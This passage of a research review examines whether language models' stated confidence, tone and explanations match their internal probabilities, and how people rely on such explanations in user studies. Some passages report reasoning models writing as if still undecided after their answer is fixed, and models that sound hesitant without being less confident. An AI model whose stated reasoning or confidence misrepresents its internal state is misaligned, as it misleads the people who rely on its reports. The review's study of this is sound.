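Stated confidence averaged 94.46% over the five datasets and two kinds of explanation. A number that is nearly always close to 100% can't tell a reader which explanations to doubt, so Tanneru and colleagues also measured stability. They collected explanations for ten paraphrases of each question, or five samples for the same wording. For two step-by-step explanations a and b, the agreement is the share of steps that have a match in the other explanation:

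$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{matched steps in } a + \text{matched steps in } b}{N_a + N_b}$$

where N_a and N_b are the numbers of steps. If two of three steps in one explanation and both steps in the other have a match, the agreement is 4/5 = 0.80.

Tanneru and colleagues conclude that correct answers come with more stable explanations, but only four of the 20 significance tests in their appendix have a p-value below 0.05, and all four are for InstructGPT. They also report that more stable explanations are more faithful, but they base this on the averages of five datasets, so it can't show which individual explanations are faithful.

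### Stated confidence and the answer's probability

Open models give researchers access to token probabilities, which can be compared directly with the confidence a model states. Zhang and colleagues prompted 30 models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10. On eight classification tasks, the correlation between stated confidence and the answer's probability averaged only 0.135 over individual inputs. When they first averaged both numbers for each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation was 0.483. Combinations with higher average stated confidence thus tend to have higher average probabilities, but this is little help in deciding whether to trust a single answer.

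Models trained to follow instructions had a slightly higher correlation than their base models (0.172 against 0.118, a difference that could be chance). But their stated confidence was further from the probability and had a higher expected calibration error (0.287 against 0.191). Both numbers tend to cluster near the top of the scale in these models. A wider spread of stated confidence went with a higher correlation but also with a larger distance between the two numbers, so, as with importance scores, one number could be a better predictor of the other without being closer to it.

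Prompts mostly changed how confident the models sounded. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text raised the stated confidence and weakened its link to the probability. Asking the models to report their final-layer probabilities made no significant difference.

### Training the expressed confidence

Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Confidence Alignment*, trained three models to state the probability of their own answer token. For each training question, they made a copy of the model's response in which that probability replaced the stated confidence. They then used Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a model to prefer one response over another, to favour the corrected copy. These are the averages over four multiple-choice datasets, with the gap in percentage points:

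| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Spearman's ρ before | Spearman's ρ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.91 | 5.03 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.96 | 48.93 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.67 | 44.03 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

The method halved Gemma's gap and more than doubled Mistral's. Gemma's two confidences were already mostly between 90% and 100%, and Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues suspect that training narrowed the gap partly by pushing the stated numbers together at the top of the scale. The higher rank correlation suggests that this doesn't fully explain the change.

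Mistral's error looks like a systematic shift. On the CosmosQA dataset, the gap between its stated confidence and the probability averaged 52.47 points, and the signed error had a standard deviation of 23.23, so the signed error must have averaged at least 47 points in one direction. The training method may allow this because it rewards a larger difference in probability between the preferred and the rejected response, which a model can achieve by making the original number unlikely without making the right one likely.

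Eikema and colleagues train a model to express its confidence in words instead of numbers. They sample ten answers to each question, estimate the confidence in each answer from its agreement with the others, and add a matching phrase, such as "very likely". They then train the model on its own answers with these phrases included. In one example, the model before this training names Bruce Beresford as the director of *Two of Us* without expressing doubt. After training, it answers that it is "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley directed the film. This is an odd way to answer a question, but it usefully warns the reader that the model has low confidence in the name.

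Their measure, cMFG, sorts answers into ten bins by confidence, averages 1 minus the gap between tone and confidence in each bin, and then averages the bins. For OLMo2 13B, a small open model, training raised cMFG from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Asking the model to express its uncertainty, without this training, gave only 0.58. The gains were similar on two datasets not used in training, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

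Eikema and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score for a tone unrelated to confidence, which is correct for a model that always sounds certain. But a model that added "possible" to every answer would score about 0.75, because a constant tone of 0.50 gives an average gap of 0.25 over ten equally weighted bins. The trained model's 0.78 is therefore less impressive than the comparison with 0.52 suggests. The published answers use different phrases for different levels of confidence, so the model isn't simply adding the same hedge to every answer, but a constant baseline is as necessary here as it was for sentence scores.

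In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) reward a model when the confidence it states for each sentence matches the agreement among its samples. Among responses that do this well, the training gives extra weight to those where the model also accurately predicts its own success. A second model then rewrites the numbers as natural phrases. Liu and colleagues report improvements of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning.

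Other training methods aim at correctness instead. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) gives a model that states confidence p a reward of 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

$$q(2p - p^2) - (1-q)p^2 = 2pq - p^2$$

which is highest at p = q. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 but is right 70% of the time on such questions, this reward teaches it to state 0.70. The statement is then well calibrated, but the gap from the model's own probability is 0.25. Direct Confidence Alignment would teach the same model to state 0.95.

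### Reasoning that sounds unsure

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compares how confident each step sounds with the model's internal confidence in that step, for seven models on mathematics, science, law and other reasoning tasks. Another language model rated how confident each step sounded, from 0 to 1. As in cMFG, the score for each step is 1 minus the gap between that rating and the internal confidence.

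The rank correlation between tone and internal confidence over individual steps varied widely across three ways of estimating that confidence. It was 0.445 when the estimate came from how concentrated the next-token probabilities were, 0.210 when the estimate also used the model's hidden states and carried confidence over from earlier steps, and 0.163 when it came from agreement among ten new continuations from the same point. Whether the tone of a step accurately reflects the model's confidence therefore depends partly on what counts as confidence.

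On HLE, a set of expert questions, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was right 6.3% of the time. The confidence of its tone averaged 0.68, and its internal confidence averaged between 0.65 and 0.73, depending on the estimate. These averages match well, but both are about ten times the accuracy.

Gani and colleagues also compared ordinary models with versions trained on reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1. On a set of graduate-level questions, this training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average tone from 0.804 to 0.463, while the hidden-state estimate of its confidence rose slightly, from 0.841 to 0.888. The model learned to write with more hesitation and self-correction without becoming less confident. The dataset score fell from 0.821 to 0.529. The base-rate problem may explain part of that drop, since the ordinary model's tone and confidence were both high on average.

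In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) give a reason to think that some of the hesitation in a model's writing reflects real uncertainty. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B before the model had finished writing. Backtracking and similar moments occurred almost only in responses where the probes detected a large change in the likely answer. On easy questions, however, the probes could identify the answer long before it appeared in the text, while the model kept writing as if the question were still open.

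The two results needn't conflict. Boppana and colleagues studied large reasoning models, while the Llama model that wrote hesitant phrases had been trained on another model's texts. It may have learned to produce the phrases without the changes of mind that accompanied them in the other model.

The content of the reasoning may carry less information than its tone. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) gave models documents that contradicted what they had learned in training. Pieces of reasoning that led to opposite conclusions on the same question were 96% as similar to each other as pieces that led to the same conclusion. Two texts about the same question would share much of their vocabulary anyway, so the figure doesn't show that the reasoning is irrelevant to the choice. The study did find that the text carried a weak signal of confidence.

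### What transfers from the classifier case

The 2020 test could be adapted directly. A regression would predict the answer's probability from the rated tone of the explanation, and its MAE would measure Confidence Indication. Up-sampling would matter even more than it did for BERT, because instruction-trained models often give probabilities close to 1.

Attribution methods also work on language models, and integrated gradients for an answer token remain complete, meaning that the attributions sum to the difference between the output and its baseline. But if the model writes its explanation before the answer, that sum is divided between the words of the prompt and those of the explanation. Suppose "positive" has log-odds of 3.9, or a probability of 0.98, and the baseline log-odds are 0. The review's words might contribute 0.3 and the explanation's words 3.6. A heat map of the review alone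 would correspond to a probability of only 0.57. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns against using the importance of generated text to answer a question about the prompt.

Longer answers raise another problem, because a model can be confident in an answer without being confident in its exact wording. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) computes importance scores for the log-probability of the whole output, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of only 0.12. Complete scores for that sentence would reflect this low probability, even if every other wording gave the same answer.

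Written explanations can give the reason a model is unsure, which a heat map can't. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) introduced CLUE, a method that finds passages in a claim and its evidence that agree or conflict, and has the model explain how they affect its uncertainty. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), CLUE does this either by putting examples in the prompt or by steering the model's attention to those passages. In tests with three language models and two fact-checking datasets, CLUE's explanations matched the model's uncertainty more closely than explanations from a prompt without the passages. For the conflicting review, such an explanation could point out that the praise for the acting supports a positive label while the complaint about the script supports a negative one, which the reader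 couldn't learn from "60%" or "possibly positive".

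## What does a mismatch mean for people who rely on explanations?

In 2021, Atanasova and colleagues trained their model to narrow the confidence gap and concluded that a narrower gap makes it easier to judge the model's confidence from the explanation alone. Their evidence was the smaller gap itself, and they report no test with people. Other researchers' experiments suggest that people often miss the model's confidence in an explanation even when they could work it out, and respond more reliably when a number or phrase states it.

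### Three displays

Suppose a fact-checker is deciding whether to publish a verdict on a claim. The model labels the claim "refuted" with a probability of 0.55, and its explanation highlights one sentence of the source document in the strongest colour. If the model is calibrated, about 45 of every 100 labels with that probability are wrong.

If the display shows only the explanation, the fact-checker will probably treat the claim as settled. If she published 100 such verdicts without checking them, about 45 would be wrong. The opposite mismatch, a faint highlight with a label confidence of 0.99, would waste her time instead, because she would check 100 labels to find one error.

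If the display shows only the label confidence, the explanation can't mislead the user. She knows she should check the claim, but not where in the document to start.

When she has both, she sees "55%" next to a sentence that seems conclusive. She may trust the sentence and ignore the number, or let the number lead her to dismiss a sentence that is good evidence. She may also think the 55% applies to the sentence rather than the label. But the mismatch could also help her by prompting her to look for a second sentence that supports the claim.

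### Good explanations of wrong answers

The highlighted sentence may be true and relevant even if the label is wrong. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) studied such cases with 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. For each of 80 X-rays, an AI suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered that it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. Each participant saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, separately from whether the suggestion was right.

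Across all images, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four displays. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with written explanations than with both kinds together, and 6.2 points less accurate than with heat maps. The worst case was a wrong suggestion with a written explanation from the more correct half, where participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation.

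Heat maps also lowered accuracy, by 4.9 points compared with no explanation, when a good map accompanied a wrong suggestion or a poor map accompanied a right one. When the quality of the explanation matched that of the suggestion, a map combined with text raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation, though the paper also gives 4.3 points for what seems to be the same comparison. Several of these differences reach only p < 0.05 before correction for multiple tests, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

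Participants didn't notice which explanations were misleading them. They liked the written ones best, and they judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate.

Kayser and colleagues neither varied nor displayed the model's confidence, so they didn't measure the effect of a confidence gap. But when a calibrated model assigns labels a confidence of 0.55, nearly half of them are wrong. Showing strong explanations for all of these labels would therefore often pair a wrong label with a good explanation, the combination that did harm in their study.

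### Do people read confidence from importance scores?

Developers of explanation methods have hoped that a weak or divided explanation would warn people about an uncertain prediction. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Their participants used eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and marital status, to guess whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then saw the AI's prediction, or in some conditions learned only that it had made one, and could switch to it. The 40 cases were split equally among five bands of label confidence, from 50–60% to 90–100%.

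Half of the 72 participants in the first experiment also saw the label confidence, phrased as how many times out of 10 the model is right about similar people. These participants switched to the AI much more often when its confidence was above 80%. The others switched at about the same rate whatever the confidence was.

In the second experiment, nine new participants saw a bar chart of Shapley values, including a bar for the base chance, instead of the confidence. Because Shapley values have the completeness property, participants could in principle have added up the bars to see how close the decision was, but there is no sign that anyone did. They switched about equally often at every confidence level, as did people who saw neither an explanation nor a confidence.

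Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants only checked whether the longest bars made sense. They give two examples of low-confidence predictions in which marital status was the main reason for predicting a high income. That reason sounds sensible, and it would often have the longest bar in confident predictions too.

This is the most direct evidence on whether people can judge a model's confidence from importance scores, and it is discouraging. But nine participants are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and adding up bars of two colours is harder than reading the 2021 model's single score for its best sentence. The result is mainly a reason for caution about the 2020 study's measure of Confidence Indication, which used a regression in place of a human reader.

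Two other studies found similar limits by asking people to predict or manipulate a model. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), participants edited hotel reviews to lower a classifier's probability for its original label, "genuine" or "fake". They did no better with popular explanations of BERT's individual predictions than with no explanation, but a list of word weights from a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT did help. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that people learned from heat maps about some of the image features a network responds to, but that the maps helped them very little to predict its output for new images.

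### Explanations adapted to the model's confidence

If people don't notice that an explanation is weak, a designer could make the weakness more obvious. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a study of 1,626 users who either judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answered questions from a law-school admission test. Their adaptive explanation highlighted evidence for only the predicted label when the model's confidence was high, and added evidence for the runner-up when confidence was low.

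One of their screens closely resembles the fact-checker's case. The model wrongly labels a book review "positive" with 62.7% confidence and highlights its most positive sentence. Because the confidence is low, it also highlights the most negative sentence in another colour. An ordinary explanation would show the user only the positive sentence.

The model mislabelled eight of the 50 reviews in each set, and seven of those eight were among the 25 with two-sided explanations. Users who saw these explanations agreed with the model's uncertain predictions less often than users who saw evidence for only one label. But adaptive explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks compared with showing confidence alone (p = 0.31, 0.28 and 0.87), and a warning that the model may be wrong is of little use to someone who can't work out the right answer. On beer reviews,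 accuracy was 89% when users saw only the label and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw evidence for the predicted label.

Bansal and colleagues showed the model's confidence in every condition with an AI, so their results don't show whether an adapted explanation would help a reader who can't see that confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to answering that. Its 301 participants read a question and a language model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right without ever seeing the model's own probability.

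With the models' ordinary explanations, participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that they gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one was about 0.59 or 0.60 for each of the three models, compared with 0.50 for guessing. On the same measure, the models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78.

A second experiment, with 179 of the participants, varied how sure the explanation sounded ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and how long it was. Each question appeared about equally often in each style, whatever the model's own probability. Participants' estimates closely followed how sure the explanation sounded, and also rose with its length. Longer explanations didn't help people separate right answers from wrong ones, with a score of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare phrase such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

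Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's probability. For these responses, participants' estimates were better calibrated, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people who had read the ordinary explanations. This benefit was simulated, because nobody in the experiment used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because most participants knew too little about the subjects to correct the model.

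Evidence supports the idea that a smaller gap helps people judge a model when explanations are written. But the phrase alone worked at least as well as a full explanation, so participants may have used it as a confidence display and ignored the reasons. A darker or paler highlight may not work the same way, because it has no agreed meaning. Readers could take it as certainty, relevance or emphasis.

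### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the gap between confidence in a classifier's label and confidence in its importance scores. The wording experiment is the closest, but it used text explanations rather than importance scores.

A suitable experiment could use the fact-checker's task. For each claim, participants would see the model's label and a document with one highlighted sentence. The experimenters would choose claims with a label confidence of about 0.60 or 0.95 from a calibrated model, and would make the highlight pale or dark independently of that confidence. They would highlight the same sentence in both versions, so only its apparent strength would differ. Half the participants would also see the label confidence as a number. This gives eight conditions, and the highlight would match the label confidence in four of them.

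Participants should estimate both how confident the model is and how likely its label is to be right. The 2021 claim concerns only the first estimate. They should then accept the label, reject it or read the document, so that the experiment also measures the time spent on unnecessary checks. If the claim is right, participants who aren't shown the number should estimate the model's confidence much better in the matched conditions. If displaying the number makes agreement unnecessary, that advantage should disappear for participants who see it.

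The experiment should also include gaps of a realistic size. A pale highlight on a 0.95 prediction is a large mismatch, but training reduced the average gap on film reviews by only 0.07, from 0.12 to 0.05. Readers may not see a difference that small in a shade of yellow. Rounding to the nearest tenth, as Zhang and colleagues did, would often hide it in a displayed number too.

A small effect also requires more people. Suppose each participant sees both versions, and the difference between their average errors has a standard deviation of 0.15 across participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference δ at the usual 5% level, the experiment needs about

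$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.15}{\delta}\right)^2$$

participants. That is 18 for a difference of 0.10 and 71 for a difference of 0.05. If readers turn out to benefit only from large reductions in the gap, the improvement from training may have no practical value for them.

### Is it enough to show the probability?

A classifier already outputs its label confidence, so a designer can display that number instead of leaving people to infer it from an explanation. The income experiment favours this solution, since people used the number and not the bars. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) also found that the odds of people relying on an AI were about 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high as when it was low, and that people reported less mental effort when its confidence was high.

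A newer experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, found a similar result. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's average confidence in their own decisions was 5.78 with explanations of the model's uncertainty, 5.70 with explanations of its verdict and 5.78 with no explanation, so the kind of explanation made no difference. Their confidence did vary with whether the model's certainty was high or low, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

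Many readers may ignore the model's confidence. Bansal and colleagues analysed 409 users' descriptions of how they had worked with an AI, and only 22% mentioned its confidence. Some of the others may have used it without saying so. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people who answered questions together with an AI, the displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to the AI's answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

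In the user study for *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, five medical experts who saw uncertainty scores agreed with wrong classifications of blood cells in 12 of 30 responses. These responses don't necessarily show that the experts disregarded the scores, because some of the wrong classifications had low uncertainty scores and an expert who followed the scores would have accepted them.

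Readers can also misunderstand the number. They could take "55%" to mean that the label is right 55 times out of 100, that 55% of the evidence supports it, or that the whole system is 55% accurate. The last confusion matters because people respond to figures about whole systems. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) found that percentages shifted people's trust towards the better of two models, with an effect size of 0.695. Those percentages seem to describe each model's overall accuracy, which doesn't help people decide which individual labels to check.

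The strongest reply is that explanations often appear without the label's probability. A screenshot of a heat map in a slide or a case file, for example, may show only the label. Atanasova and colleagues mention the right in European law to an explanation of a decision, and someone who receives such an explanation may get only the reasons. In these situations, a strong explanation makes an uncertain label seem more certain than it is, and the reader has no way to correct that impression.

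That is a good argument against hiding the model's confidence, but only a moderate one for making agreement a condition of transparency. Whether an explanation agrees with the label depends on the measure, so a developer could pass by choosing a favourable measure. A strict rule would also penalise accurate explanations, such as one showing that a confident label rests on a hundred weak cues. It seems more sensible to require a calibrated probability with every explanation, and agreement only when the probability has to be left out. Even when the probability is shown, users still need to be told why a strong highlight appears next to a low number.

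### When the model is overconfident

Agreement can do harm if the model's confidence is too high. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that only 26% of participants who worked with an overconfident AI noticed the problem. Participants in this group adopted the AI's advice 70% of the time, compared with 57% for those with a well-calibrated AI. The rate at which they followed wrong advice was also higher, at 41% compared with 28%.

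Explanations that match a model's inflated confidence would probably make its errors harder to catch, though no study has tested this directly. Suppose a model labels 100 claims with a confidence of 0.95 but gets 30 of them wrong. Its explanations have low confidence for 20 of the wrong labels and 10 of the right ones. A fact-checker who checks every label with a low-confidence explanation reads 30 documents and catches 20 of the 30 errors. If training then raises the confidence of every explanation to 0.95, she can no longer use it to choose which labels to check.

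Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the AI's prediction first and then its explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8% after the prediction and 48.8% after the explanation, well below the 76% they had been told to expect from the AI. Their confidence still rose during the task.

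Designers can avoid much of this danger by calibrating the model before matching the explanation's confidence to the model's. In the example, the model's confidence would fall to about 0.70, and matched explanations would look weaker for all 100 claims, but users still couldn't tell from them which 30 were wrong. To help with that, an explanation has to contain information that the model's confidence doesn't, and forcing the two to agree may remove it.

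### What a designer can do now

The best-supported choice is to show a calibrated confidence for each prediction, in words that are hard to misread. The fact-checker's screen could show "Refuted. Labels like this one are right about 55 times in 100." Highlights should use one colour scale for all documents, with a legend that explains whether a dark shade means relevance or support for the label.

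When confidence is low, the screen should also highlight the best evidence for the other label. Bansal and colleagues found that this made people less inclined to follow the model's uncertain predictions, but no more accurate. Unlike many of their participants, the fact-checker can consult other sources. When the model's confidence falls below a set level, the screen could therefore send her the claim for a full check instead of asking her to accept or reject the label immediately.

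Written explanations should be short and open with a phrase that matches the model's calibrated confidence, since readers respond to both length and wording. For images, the X-ray study supports combining text with a heat map rather than using text alone.

Designers should test explanations on cases where the model is wrong, and count how often people accept the wrong label. In the X-ray study, written explanations led clinicians to accept more of the AI's mistakes, but asking users which explanation they prefer would have favoured the written ones.
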